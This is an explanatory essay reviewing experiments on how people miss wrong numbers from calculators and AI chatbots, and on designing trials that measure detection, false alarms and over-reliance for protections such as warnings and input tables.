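The experiment closest to this subject used calculators. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) told American undergraduates that they were helping to test a tutoring program. The students answered maths problems with an on-screen calculator that the researchers had programmed to give wrong results on certain ones.

In the first study, 120 students used a calculator that added 15% to two answers, and another 120 used one that worked. The second study, with 120 new students, raised the 15% to 120% and included two other kinds of error, a wrong sign and an impossibly large product. The third repeated the second with 122 students and offered the best performers a chance to win a $5 gift card.

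LaCour and colleagues counted students as suspicious of the calculator if they re-entered the calculation or overrode the calculator's answer with the right one. The table shows the share of calculator users who did either.

| Problem | Correct answer | Calculator's answer | Suspicious, no reward | Suspicious, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) | Not tested |
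| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7%) | Not tested |
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | About 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

The percentages here are calculated from the paper's counts. For two of the results with a reward, the paper prints 52.21% and 38.30%, but its counts give 55% and 30%.

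Students with a working calculator almost never retyped these calculations, so retyping was a sign of doubt. When the researchers invited comments at the end of the first study, only 4 of the 120 students with the rigged calculator said they had suspected it. In the second study 39% did, and in the third 44% did.

Nearly four in five students showed no doubt that 60 was the answer to 1994 − 1942. The last digits alone rule it out, since 4 − 2 is 2. LaCour and colleagues cite earlier research in which students almost never estimated an answer before calculating and rarely evaluated it afterwards.

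### What helped the students notice

Students with better general number skills were more likely to become suspicious in all three studies, but they were no less likely to use the calculator in the first place.

Concrete wording also helped when the error was large. Half the students saw the subtraction as bare numbers, and half saw it as a question about how old their grandmother, born in 1942, was in 1994. In the second study, concrete wording raised the odds of suspicion about eightfold among students with equal number skills, though the true effect could plausibly be from 3 to 24 times. In a comparison of the studies, making the error bigger had no clear effect on students who saw only bare numbers.

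A likely reason is that the story lets people use knowledge they already have. A student may not notice anything odd about 114 as the difference between two four-digit numbers, but knows that a woman born in 1942 can't be 114 in 1994. The wording made no clear difference when the calculator showed 60, which is an ordinary age for a grandmother. Concrete wording therefore does little to help people notice the errors of about 1% that language models tend to make in multiplication.

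Two other measures did not clearly help. The researchers hoped that a four-second delay before the calculator displayed an answer would prompt students to estimate, but it did not make them more suspicious. Students who could win a gift card did better on the maths questions overall than students in the earlier studies, but they were not clearly more suspicious of the calculator.

Roughly 15% of the students did not know how to work out 15% of 21. They could not have checked the answers without help, so a reminder to check would have done little for them.

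The results may not apply directly to chatbots. A real calculator rarely gives a wrong result unless someone presses the wrong key, so the students had better reason to trust their calculators than a user has to trust a chatbot. But unlike a calculator, a chatbot can surround a wrong number with a persuasive explanation.

### Comparing a number with its source

People are better at noticing wrong numbers when the correct number is in front of them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to judge whether figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports were correct. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." Scope 3 covers indirect emissions along a company's supply chain. The researchers had prepared all the figures attributed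 to the AI themselves, so they knew which were wrong and why.

Everyone saw ten tables. The results come from the last seven, in which four of the suggested figures were wrong.

| Planted error | Share of cases in which people caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as one with two digits confused | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or the wrong type of emissions | About 77% |
| Number that broke the rules on what to count | 31% |

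The errors in the last row resemble method errors, and people missed more than two-thirds of them even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. People also rejected a correct answer because they misunderstood the rules. In one table, from BlackBerry, the suggestion was correct but made sense only to someone who knew two ways of counting emissions from electricity. Only 21% of participants handled it correctly.

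The 82% for misspelt numbers is far above the 21% and 7% who doubted the calculator's smaller errors. The participants, tasks and measures differed, but a plausible explanation is that Beck's participants knew their job was to find mistakes and could compare two numbers on one screen, while the calculator's users had nothing to compare the answer with unless they worked it out again.

People spent about as long on screens with a wrong suggestion (54 seconds on average) as on screens with a correct one (55 seconds), so errors did not usually make them slow down.

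### When correcting an error takes effort

Beck and colleagues also required half the participants to type the right value whenever they rejected a figure. These participants corrected fewer of the wrong figures. Bengio and colleagues cite this result as evidence that people correct fewer AI errors when doing so takes extra effort.

That summary is accurate, but it omits the benefit that people who had to type a value also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for participants' characteristics. The extra effort seems to have discouraged objections to correct and incorrect figures alike.

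Whether fewer objections are good depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose a share e of its answers is wrong, and a protection makes people reject an extra share a of the wrong answers and an extra share b of the right ones. The share of answers that people judge correctly then changes by

e × a − (1 − e) × b

If a protection makes people reject 10 percentage points more of the wrong answers, but also 10 points more of the correct ones, its effect depends on how many answers are wrong. When four in seven are wrong, as in this experiment, the share of answers people judge correctly rises by about 1.4 points. When only 2% are wrong, it falls by 9.6 points. This calculation counts both mistakes equally, which often understates the protection's value. Someone who rejects a correct loan payment figure may spend a minute checking it with a calculator, while accepting a wrong one could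 cost them hundreds of pounds.

The same reasoning applies to the finding that people sceptical of AI did better. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI at least a week earlier, the sceptics missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. But they also rejected more correct figures, so their advantage could shrink or reverse with a model that is nearly always right.

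The experiment also tested first impressions by showing participants either three correct or three wrong suggestions at the start. This made no meaningful difference to how they judged the rest. Bengio and colleagues cite other research in which early experience with a system strongly affected later behaviour, but three examples may be too few to change someone's existing opinion of AI.

### Advice that people cannot check

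A user who knows nothing about a subject may have no source to compare an answer with and no estimate of their own. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) created this situation with film trivia in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. None of the questions required a calculation. Everyone could decline to answer, and some participants could consult a language model that was almost always wrong on these questions.

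In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with AI available. In the second, the rates were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments also tested a small reward. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Reward | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
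|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 (automatic advice) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 (automatic advice) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When no reward was offered, people with AI gave about a third as many right answers as people without it (9.2% against 27.5% across the three experiments). They were also much more confident, averaging 75.9 out of 100 in Study 2, which measured confidence, against 29.6 for people without AI.

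People with AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers or never looked for them. This made the loss larger than if they had used the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge. In Study 3, the averages imply that participants offered a reward lost about 6 cents per question with AI and half a cent without it.

The reward helped a little. People consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 in Study 3, and they got more answers right. The researchers had expected AI to weaken the effect of a reward on people's willingness to decline, but found no sign of this.

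Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the AI can't have been sensible delegation, because its advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and someone who has found chatbots reliable on general knowledge could reasonably prefer an AI's answer to a vague memory of a film. The experiments show how much harm a wrong answer does when people can't recognise it, which is slightly different from whether trusting it was irrational. Marcoccia and colleagues also point out that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

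Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether an AI's answers were right. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident. Neither rewards nor time pressure removed this effect, which Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender.

### Experts and people who resist advice

Other studies find much less deference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that found automation bias with studies that didn't. Five of the studies that found bias recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three others tested experts on tasks from their own work and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks.

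The survey suggests that many laboratory participants had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly. This is probably part of the explanation, but rewards made no clear difference to the students with the rigged calculator or to the people checking emissions figures. All these rewards were small, so the results are weak evidence of how someone choosing a mortgage would behave. Experts also know different things from online workers, so it is hard to separate the effects of knowledge and motivation in these studies.

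*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked pathology experts to estimate a percentage from tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice, and classed each estimate as above or below 25%. In 560 assessments, the experts switched sides to agree with the AI only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38 (about 7% of all assessments).

The 7% understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI agreed with the expert or was right. Time pressure didn't make such switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

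Military training may also help people resist wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with West Point cadets on a task in which they identified something, saw advice and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation 9.0% of the time, and cadets 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, and cadets didn't seem any readier than the public to accept it when it was correct.

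These results seem to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that training doesn't prevent automation bias. But the cadets had chosen a military career and differed from the public in many ways, so training may not explain the results. The study also covered only errors of commission.

People may lose expertise they stop using. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by 6% three months after AI support was introduced.

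### General and specific warnings

ChatGPT and Gemini display a short notice that AI can make mistakes. The notice takes almost no effort to add, but it is the same for every answer, so it can't show which numbers are wrong. At best, it makes people a little more careful with every answer.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether more detailed warnings work better. 116 people saw only the general notice, and 384 first read a series of cards that each described a risk of language models, gave an example conversation and explained what was wrong with the reply. Everyone then did a non-quantitative task in which they looked at five ready-made health conversations and answered questions about trust.

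People who read the cards averaged 2.73 on a 1-to-5 scale of trust, compared with 3.13 for those who didn't. The difference is a little under half a standard deviation (d = −0.45). If the scores follow a bell curve, there is about a 62% chance that a randomly chosen person who read the cards would trust the AI less than a randomly chosen person who didn't, where 50% would mean no effect. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Adding an explanation of how language models work had no clear further effect.

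The cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to rely on AI. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who knew more about AI did gain confidence from the cards, while those who disliked analytical thinking lost some. The cards may therefore leave non-experts who know little about AI more worried and no better at judging an answer.

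The experiment measured attitudes straight after the warning, so it can't show whether people would accept fewer wrong answers. It also had no group without a warning, so the effect of the short notice is unknown. Zhou and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that lower trust can lead people to avoid a system altogether. For arithmetic, that would be a loss, since the best models at a high reasoning setting rarely get an everyday sum wrong.

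Reading the cards also takes time, and few people would do it before every question. A designer could show a single card before a user's first question about tax or loans, describing a relevant failure such as an invented tax allowance.

### Marking doubtful answers

A product can instead signal doubt only where it is warranted, by hedging the wording, highlighting an uncertain passage or displaying a confidence figure. Zhou and colleagues' review of earlier work reports that displaying confidence can bring users' trust closer to a system's real reliability and reduce over-reliance. Highlighting uncertain expressions can also reduce over-reliance, but the effect varies between tasks and users.

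Hedging helps only if hedged answers are wrong more often than the others, and even then it has side effects. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a product hedges 100 answers, including 10 of the wrong ones. The 90 correct answers it hedges will look doubtful, and some users will reject them without checking. The other 10 errors appear without a hedge, and users who have learned to look for hedges may check them less carefully than before. Hedging every answer is like a general notice that answers may be wrong, since neither shows users which answers to check.

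Telling the user what is in doubt should also help. A user who reads "I assumed the annual allowance is £25,000" can look up that figure, but "This may be inaccurate" gives them nothing to check.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

People who commit to an answer before seeing the model's have something to compare it with. Bengio and colleagues report that making users think slowly and deliberately can counteract shortcuts such as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number they see. Zhou and colleagues list "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before accepting advice, among the measures that can reduce over-reliance.

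Research on advice from other people suggests why this might work. People usually move only about a third of the way from their own answer towards an adviser's, according to work that Marcoccia and colleagues cite. With a weight w of about 1/3,

final answer = own answer + w × (advice − own answer)

Someone who expected a loan payment of £200 and then heard £183.33 would settle on about £194. A person with no expectation has nothing to weigh against the advice and is more likely to accept it in full. Choosing a figure between the two makes no sense for an exact calculation, because the formula determines the payment. The guess is useful because a large gap between it and the advice gives the user a reason to check.

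The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* and the participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* all gave an answer before they saw the advice, and both groups seldom switched to a wrong one. Neither study directly shows that answering first helps, because neither included a comparison with people who saw the advice first. The studies do suggest that the main side effect of answering first is that people may reject good advice, as both the cadets and the public often did.

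Users need to make an estimate themselves. A pause alone is not enough, judging by the students whose calculator waited four seconds. Estimating takes time and irritates people who came to a chatbot to avoid the work, so it suits occasional, high-stakes decisions better than everyday questions. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that measures that force people to work without AI can remove much of its benefit.

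A non-expert can often give a range for an answer even when they can't work out the exact number. For example, someone repaying a £10,000 loan with interest over 60 months can tell that the monthly payment must be more than £10,000 ÷ 60, or about £167.

### Explanations and working

In the research that Zhou and colleagues review, explanations tended to make people rely on AI more without making them better at telling right advice from wrong, although an explanation lets the user judge the reasoning. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which misleading explanations harmed people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct.

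An explanation for a number is most useful when the user can test it. Written working lets a reader check each step, such as the partial products of 62 × 79. A statement like "I applied the standard amortisation formula, which accounts for compound interest" sounds competent but gives a non-expert nothing to check.

Even checkable working only helps people who check it. Users may take a column of figures as a sign of care and read no further, and the working then makes a wrong answer more convincing. Long working also requires more attention, which these users lack. A short version that shows the inputs, the formula in words and one or two intermediate results is probably better than a full page.

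### Rewards and accountability

Small rewards made people consult and follow a bad AI less in the film experiments, but had no clear effect on whether people noticed errors in the two studies with numbers. This may be because people in the film experiments could protect themselves by ignoring the AI, while people in the other studies had to find a particular mistake, which they may not have been able to do even when motivated.

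Making people answerable for the result may help more. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research from 2000 in which accountability for accuracy reduced over-reliance and errors of commission. An employer can require a named person to sign off a figure. This slows the work, and staff who fear blame may reject correct answers to be safe.

Bengio and colleagues also mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff rely too heavily on AI. None of this applies to a person using a chatbot at home, who already bears the full consequences of a mistake and may still not notice it.

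### Showing a number to a non-expert

People in these experiments were fairly good at comparing two numbers on a screen, but poor at noticing that a number shown alone was wrong and at applying unfamiliar rules. A product that displays numbers can therefore leave comparisons to users and handle the other two tasks in software.

Software should catch arithmetic slips. Most students didn't question a 15% error in a two-line problem, so designers can't expect users to notice a loan payment that is 5% too low. The software can run the calculation as code and compare the result with the number in the reply before the user sees it. This takes no effort from the user and doesn't raise needless suspicion when the two numbers agree.

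The user is better placed to check the inputs, and the display should make that easy. For the loan, it could look like this:

| Item | Figure | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Amount borrowed | £10,000 | Your message |
| Interest rate | 6% a year | Your message |
| Length of loan | 5 years (60 payments) | Your message |
| Monthly payment | £183.33 | Calculated |
| Total interest | £1,000 | Calculated |

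The first three rows let the borrower compare each figure with the lender's offer. The last row gives the total interest, which makes the error much easier to see, as in the earlier check of this loan. The grandmother's impossible age exposed an error in the same way, but £1,000 of interest is less absurd, so fewer people would probably notice it.

A figure that the model supplied from memory should be more prominent than one the user typed, and should have a link to its source beside it. In Beck's experiment the source table was already on the screen, and people still missed about a fifth of the copying errors. They would presumably miss more if they had to find the source themselves.

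Method errors are the hardest to handle this way. People still missed 69% of violations when the rules were printed at the foot of the screen, so a general statement of assumptions is unlikely to be enough. A short question about the user's situation may do better. For the coat with two discounts, the product could ask, "Is the extra 10% taken off the sale price or the original price?" The shopper can answer that by reading the sign, without knowing how to combine percentages. None of these experiments tested such questions, so a designer would have to try them on real users, including some whose chatbot had given the right answer.

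## Testing whether a protection works

A designer who adds a warning, a check or a new display to a chatbot has to show that it helps non-experts catch more wrong numbers without making them reject many more right ones. The best evidence is a randomised trial in which the researchers know which answers are wrong. For example, a company could use such a trial to test the display suggested earlier, a table of the inputs and total interest beside each loan payment.

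### Setting up the trial

The tasks should have exact answers that the researchers can compute themselves. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual measures of reliance fail for language models, partly because a reply can be half right or the question can have no agreed answer. Loan payment calculations avoid that problem. They also recommend planting errors in fluent, persuasive replies and logging whether people check them.

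Participants should resemble the product's users and not know the subject. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested ways of showing a model's uncertainty on medical questions and excluded anyone with a medical job. They also required a university degree, so their participants were better educated than many chatbot users. A job title is a poor guide to who understands loans, so the company could instead ask people whether some loan payments look plausible, and exclude those who can tell. It should ask a few days before the test, because asking on the day would warn participants what to look for. People who struggle with percentages should stay in, because they probably need the protection most.

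Next, the researchers prepare one correct and several wrong answers to each question. For the loan used earlier (£10,000 over five years at 6%), the correct payment is £193.33, and the wrong ones could be:

| Kind of error | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | £191.33 (one wrong digit) | £173.33 (one wrong digit) |
| Method error | £192.37 (assumes the first payment is due immediately) | £216.67 (charges interest on the full £10,000 throughout) |
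| Input error | £195.26 (loan of £10,100) | £165.73 (six years instead of five) |

The small errors are about 1% or less, and the large ones are 10% to 14%. If all the slips were large and all the method errors small, a protection that helped only with large errors would seem to work specifically on slips. Right and wrong replies should also look alike. Each question should appear with a correct answer for some participants and a wrong one for others, so that a difficult question doesn't make one kind of error look hard to spot.

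A computer then randomly assigns each participant to see either the plain reply or the reply with the table. Participants accept each answer or flag it as wrong, and they may use a calculator or open the lender's offer.

Paying participants for each correct judgement gives them little reason to check the AI's answers when most are right. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) notes that studies usually pay for a correct final decision, whether the participant worked it out or followed the AI. If 49 of 50 answers are right and each correct judgement earns 10p, someone who accepts everything makes £4.90 of a possible £5.00. The company could instead start everyone with £5 and deduct £1 for accepting a wrong answer and 4p for flagging a correct one. Accepting everything would then cost £1, and flagging everything would cost £1.96.

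For every answer, the researchers should record whether the participant accepted it, what they did to check it, how long they took and how confident they were. Software should log the checking, because people's own accounts are a poor substitute. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), many of the 1,503 Americans surveyed said that they check AI output, but a survey can't show how often they do so or whether the checking works. One of Villavicencio's participants described searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right.

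*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) recommends recording attempted and successful checks separately. This matters because people can check an AI's work and still miss an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes left a hidden defect in its code. They often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't expose the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

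The time people take to judge an answer is an equally ambiguous measure of whether a protection works. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers faster when they saw either relevant passages from the source or another AI explanation. Their judgements were about as good with the passages as with the full document, but the explanations made them rely on the AI too much and judge less accurately.

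### Measuring detection and reliance

The two basic measures are:

detection rate = wrong answers flagged ÷ all wrong answers

false alarm rate = correct answers flagged ÷ all correct answers

In this trial, over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that people accept, or 1 minus the detection rate. Under-reliance is the share of correct answers that they reject, which is the false alarm rate.

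Signal detection theory combines the two rates to separate good judgement from general suspicion. It assumes that every answer causes some amount of doubt, that wrong answers cause more on average, and that a person flags an answer when the doubt passes a personal threshold. The index d′ measures how far apart the average doubts are, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

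Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is −1.28. Someone who flags half the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones has a d′ of 1.28. Someone who flags both equally often has a d′ of 0, however suspicious they are. A second index, the criterion, measures how reluctant the person is to flag anything:

c = −[z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)] ÷ 2

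A rate of 0% or 100% would make d′ infinite. The usual remedy is to replace 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of answers behind the rate. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) also uses this method. A person who catches all four planted errors then counts as catching 87.5%. With so few errors per person, the adjustment has a large effect, so it is safer to estimate d′ for the whole group with a statistical model that allows for differences between people.

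Some trials ask people for their own answer before they see the AI's. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, did this with 400 people, who answered logic questions from a law-school admissions test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. Bo and colleagues counted only cases in which the person and the AI had disagreed:

over-reliance = switches to advice that was no better ÷ all cases where the advice was no better

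under-reliance = refusals of better advice ÷ all cases where the advice was better

If participants answer each question before seeing the AI's answer, researchers can tell whether they followed the AI or already agreed with it. But answering first may make people more careful, so the trial may show less over-reliance than will occur when people use the product. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) dealt with this by having some participants answer first and letting others go straight to the AI.

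Bo and colleagues also divide the share of good advice that people follow by the share of bad advice they follow. This ratio can mislead because it is 2 both for someone who follows 90% of good advice and 45% of bad advice and for someone who follows 20% and 10%, though the second person rejects most of the good advice. The d′ values are 1.41 for the first person and 0.44 for the second.

The last measure compares the accuracy of a person using the AI with that of the person alone and the AI alone. In Bo's logic questions, people alone were right 36.0% of the time, and the AI's advice was right about half the time by design. People with the AI were right 46.1% of the time, so the advice helped them, but they would have done slightly better by always following it. If they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it, they would have scored 62.1%.

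*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for this joint accuracy. If h is the person's accuracy alone, m is the model's, r is the share of right advice that people accept when they are wrong, and w is the share of wrong advice that they accept when they are right, then

joint accuracy = h × m + h × (1 − m) × (1 − w) + (1 − h) × m × r

The formula treats the person's mistakes and the model's as independent. For a person who is right 60% of the time alone, it gives:

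| Model's accuracy | Accepts all advice | Accepts 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 64% |
| 98% | 98% | 91% |

With the nearly perfect model, the selective person loses because most of the advice they reject is better than their own answer. A person who responds to doubt by using a calculator would avoid this loss. A trial that offers no way to check answers therefore can't show the main benefit of doubt.

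### Why lower trust is not better judgement

Suppose a warning raises the detection rate from 50% to 65%. If the false alarm rate also rises from 10% to 18.5%, d′ is still 1.28. The warning has made people more suspicious of every answer but no better at telling which are wrong. A company that planted only wrong answers would miss this because it couldn't measure false alarms.

Research on misinformation shows the same pattern. *Re-examining the bad news game* reanalyzes earlier experiments on *Bad News*, a game meant to help people resist false news. The reanalysis found that, with two exceptions, the game made players more inclined to call headlines false but no better at telling true ones from false ones.

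Lowering people's trust in AI may not make them less likely to accept what it says. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 people. Reading about why AI makes errors lowered participants' trust in AI-generated information, but a misleading AI-written article on economics still influenced them about as much as it did without the explanation. If the experiments had measured only trust, the explanation would have seemed to work.

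Villavicencio's results show that acceptance alone can mislead. Each participant saw eight AI answers, four of them wrong, with one of four displays. In the results below, the detection rate is the share of wrong answers that participants did not adopt, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct answers they did not adopt. d′ is calculated from these two rates.

| Display | Overall acceptance | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
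|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 48.3% | 17.3% | 0.90 |
| One score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 44.9% | 23.4% | 0.60 |
| A score for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 48.1% | 18.0% | 0.87 |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 73.0% | 42.7% | 11.4% | 1.02 |

Highlighting has the highest d′, even though it raised acceptance, which looks like over-reliance. The single score has the lowest d′ and lowered acceptance slightly. These differences in d′ could be due to chance, since Villavicencio and colleagues found no clear sign that the displays changed how well people separated right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy didn't differ clearly either. The table supports reporting both rates, but it is weak evidence for any of the displays.

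### What happens when errors are rare

Even a protection with a good d′ can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose users flag half of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 answers:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Share of flags that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 50 | 83% |
| 10% | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| 2% | 10 | 98 | 9% |

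When 2% of answers are wrong, a user who follows up every flag finds about ten correct answers for each error. Many users will probably stop checking. Bo and colleagues mention the same risk for static disclaimers, which people may learn to ignore after enough unfounded warnings. When half the answers are wrong, five in six flags are justified, so participants have a reason to keep checking.

Most trials are much closer to the top row than the bottom. Half the answers were wrong in Villavicencio's trial, about half were wrong in Bo's logic questions, and two of the three were wrong in *Is That Clear?* (2026), which tested chatbots that ask clarifying questions. Researchers include this many wrong answers because each one gives them a chance to measure detection. But participants who keep seeing errors are likely to stay more alert than ordinary users.

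Psychologists have measured this effect in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that it also affects radiologists and airport screeners.

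Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (a shift in the criterion of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. Small studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller. The shift was also larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right, probably because they kept seeing how rare targets were.

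A user who flags 50% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones would flag only 31% and 4% if their criterion c rose by 0.5. At a 2% error rate, about 14% of their flags would then be justified instead of 9%, but they would miss 69% of the errors. A company therefore can't assume that a detection rate measured with half the answers wrong will hold in use.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of searches and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of several methods tried in an earlier study, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets, but these bursts also increased false alarms.

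Judging a loan payment differs from searching an image because a non-expert may look straight at a method error and not recognise it, so the size of the effect may differ too. The company can test this by giving one group mostly correct answers and another group answers that are wrong half the time. It should tell participants after each answer whether they judged it correctly, but only if the product will do the same.

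### How many people and answers

Suppose the company wants to distinguish a detection rate of 50% from one of 65%. The number of independent judgements of wrong answers that it needs in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists, at 80%. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.65, n is 167.

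Several judgements by one person aren't independent, since a careful person tends to be careful every time. If each person judges k wrong answers and the correlation between their judgements is ρ, the company has to multiply n by 1 + (k − 1) × ρ. Villavicencio and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.20 when they planned their trial. With that figure, each group needs:

| Wrong answers per person | Judgements of wrong answers | People |
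|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 | 167 |
| 4 | 268 | 67 |
| 10 | 468 | 47 |

Each error added per person reduces the number of people needed by a smaller amount, and makes the trial less realistic. With 50 answers per person, one of them wrong, the company needs 334 people across the two groups. At 30 seconds an answer, each session lasts 25 minutes, about as long as Villavicencio's. A realistic error rate is therefore practical for a single comparison. Comparing all six planted errors from the loan example separately would take about 1,000 people per group, so a company might start with the two or three errors it most expects.

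It should also recruit extra people. Villavicencio and colleagues had to exclude 83 of their 275 participants for failing screening or attention checks.

The company should test the model separately to estimate how often it is wrong. A model that answers 100 independent questions correctly could still have an error rate of about 3%, since a model with that rate would get a perfect score about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). If a model makes no errors on n questions, the upper limit on its error rate is roughly 3 ÷ n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 questions without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The limit applies only to questions like the ones tested.

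### Weighing misses against false alarms

A protection that catches more errors and causes more false alarms may or may not be worth having. One way to decide is to put both mistakes in money:

cost = missed errors × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

Suppose missing a wrong loan payment costs a borrower £50 more than catching it, and a false alarm wastes £2 of their time. Without the table of inputs, borrowers flag 20% of wrong answers and 2% of correct ones. With it, they flag 50% and 10%. If 2% of 1,000 answers are wrong, the costs are:

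| | Missed errors | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the table | 16 (£800) | 19.6 (£39) | £839 |
| With the table | 10 (£500) | 98 (£196) | £696 |

The table shows a saving of £143, even though only 9% of flags are justified. At these prices, checking a flagged answer saves money on average if its chance of being wrong is above £2 ÷ (£2 + £50), or about 4%. The low share of justified flags is therefore a problem mainly because borrowers may get tired of false alarms and stop checking, which would eliminate the saving.

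The result also depends on the model's error rate. If only 0.5% of answers were wrong, the table would cost £84 more than it saved. The two options break even at an error rate of about 1.1%, so a protection may stop being worthwhile when the model improves. Extra reading time also reduces the saving. If five minutes of reading time is worth £2, ten extra seconds on each of the 1,000 answers costs £67, nearly half the saving at the 2% error rate.

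These prices are invented, and an average can hide a rare disaster. For medicine doses or tax returns, the company should repeat the calculation with the worst plausible loss.

### What existing measurements leave out

Most benchmarks test the model alone, so their scores can be a poor guide to how well people do when using it. Chang and colleagues had people answer questions from a standard benchmark by chatting with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The models' own accuracy differed by 25 percentage points on average, but the accuracy of the people using them differed by only 5 to 9 points.

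Part of the reason is what people typed. The researchers looked at more than 300 conversations in which a person ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. People often asked a slightly different question or left out a necessary fact. A trial with ready-made replies can't detect these input errors, so the company should also watch some people ask for a loan payment in their own words.

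A larger study found an even wider gap. In a 2026 trial by Bean and colleagues, summarised by Blanchard and colleagues, 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual resources.

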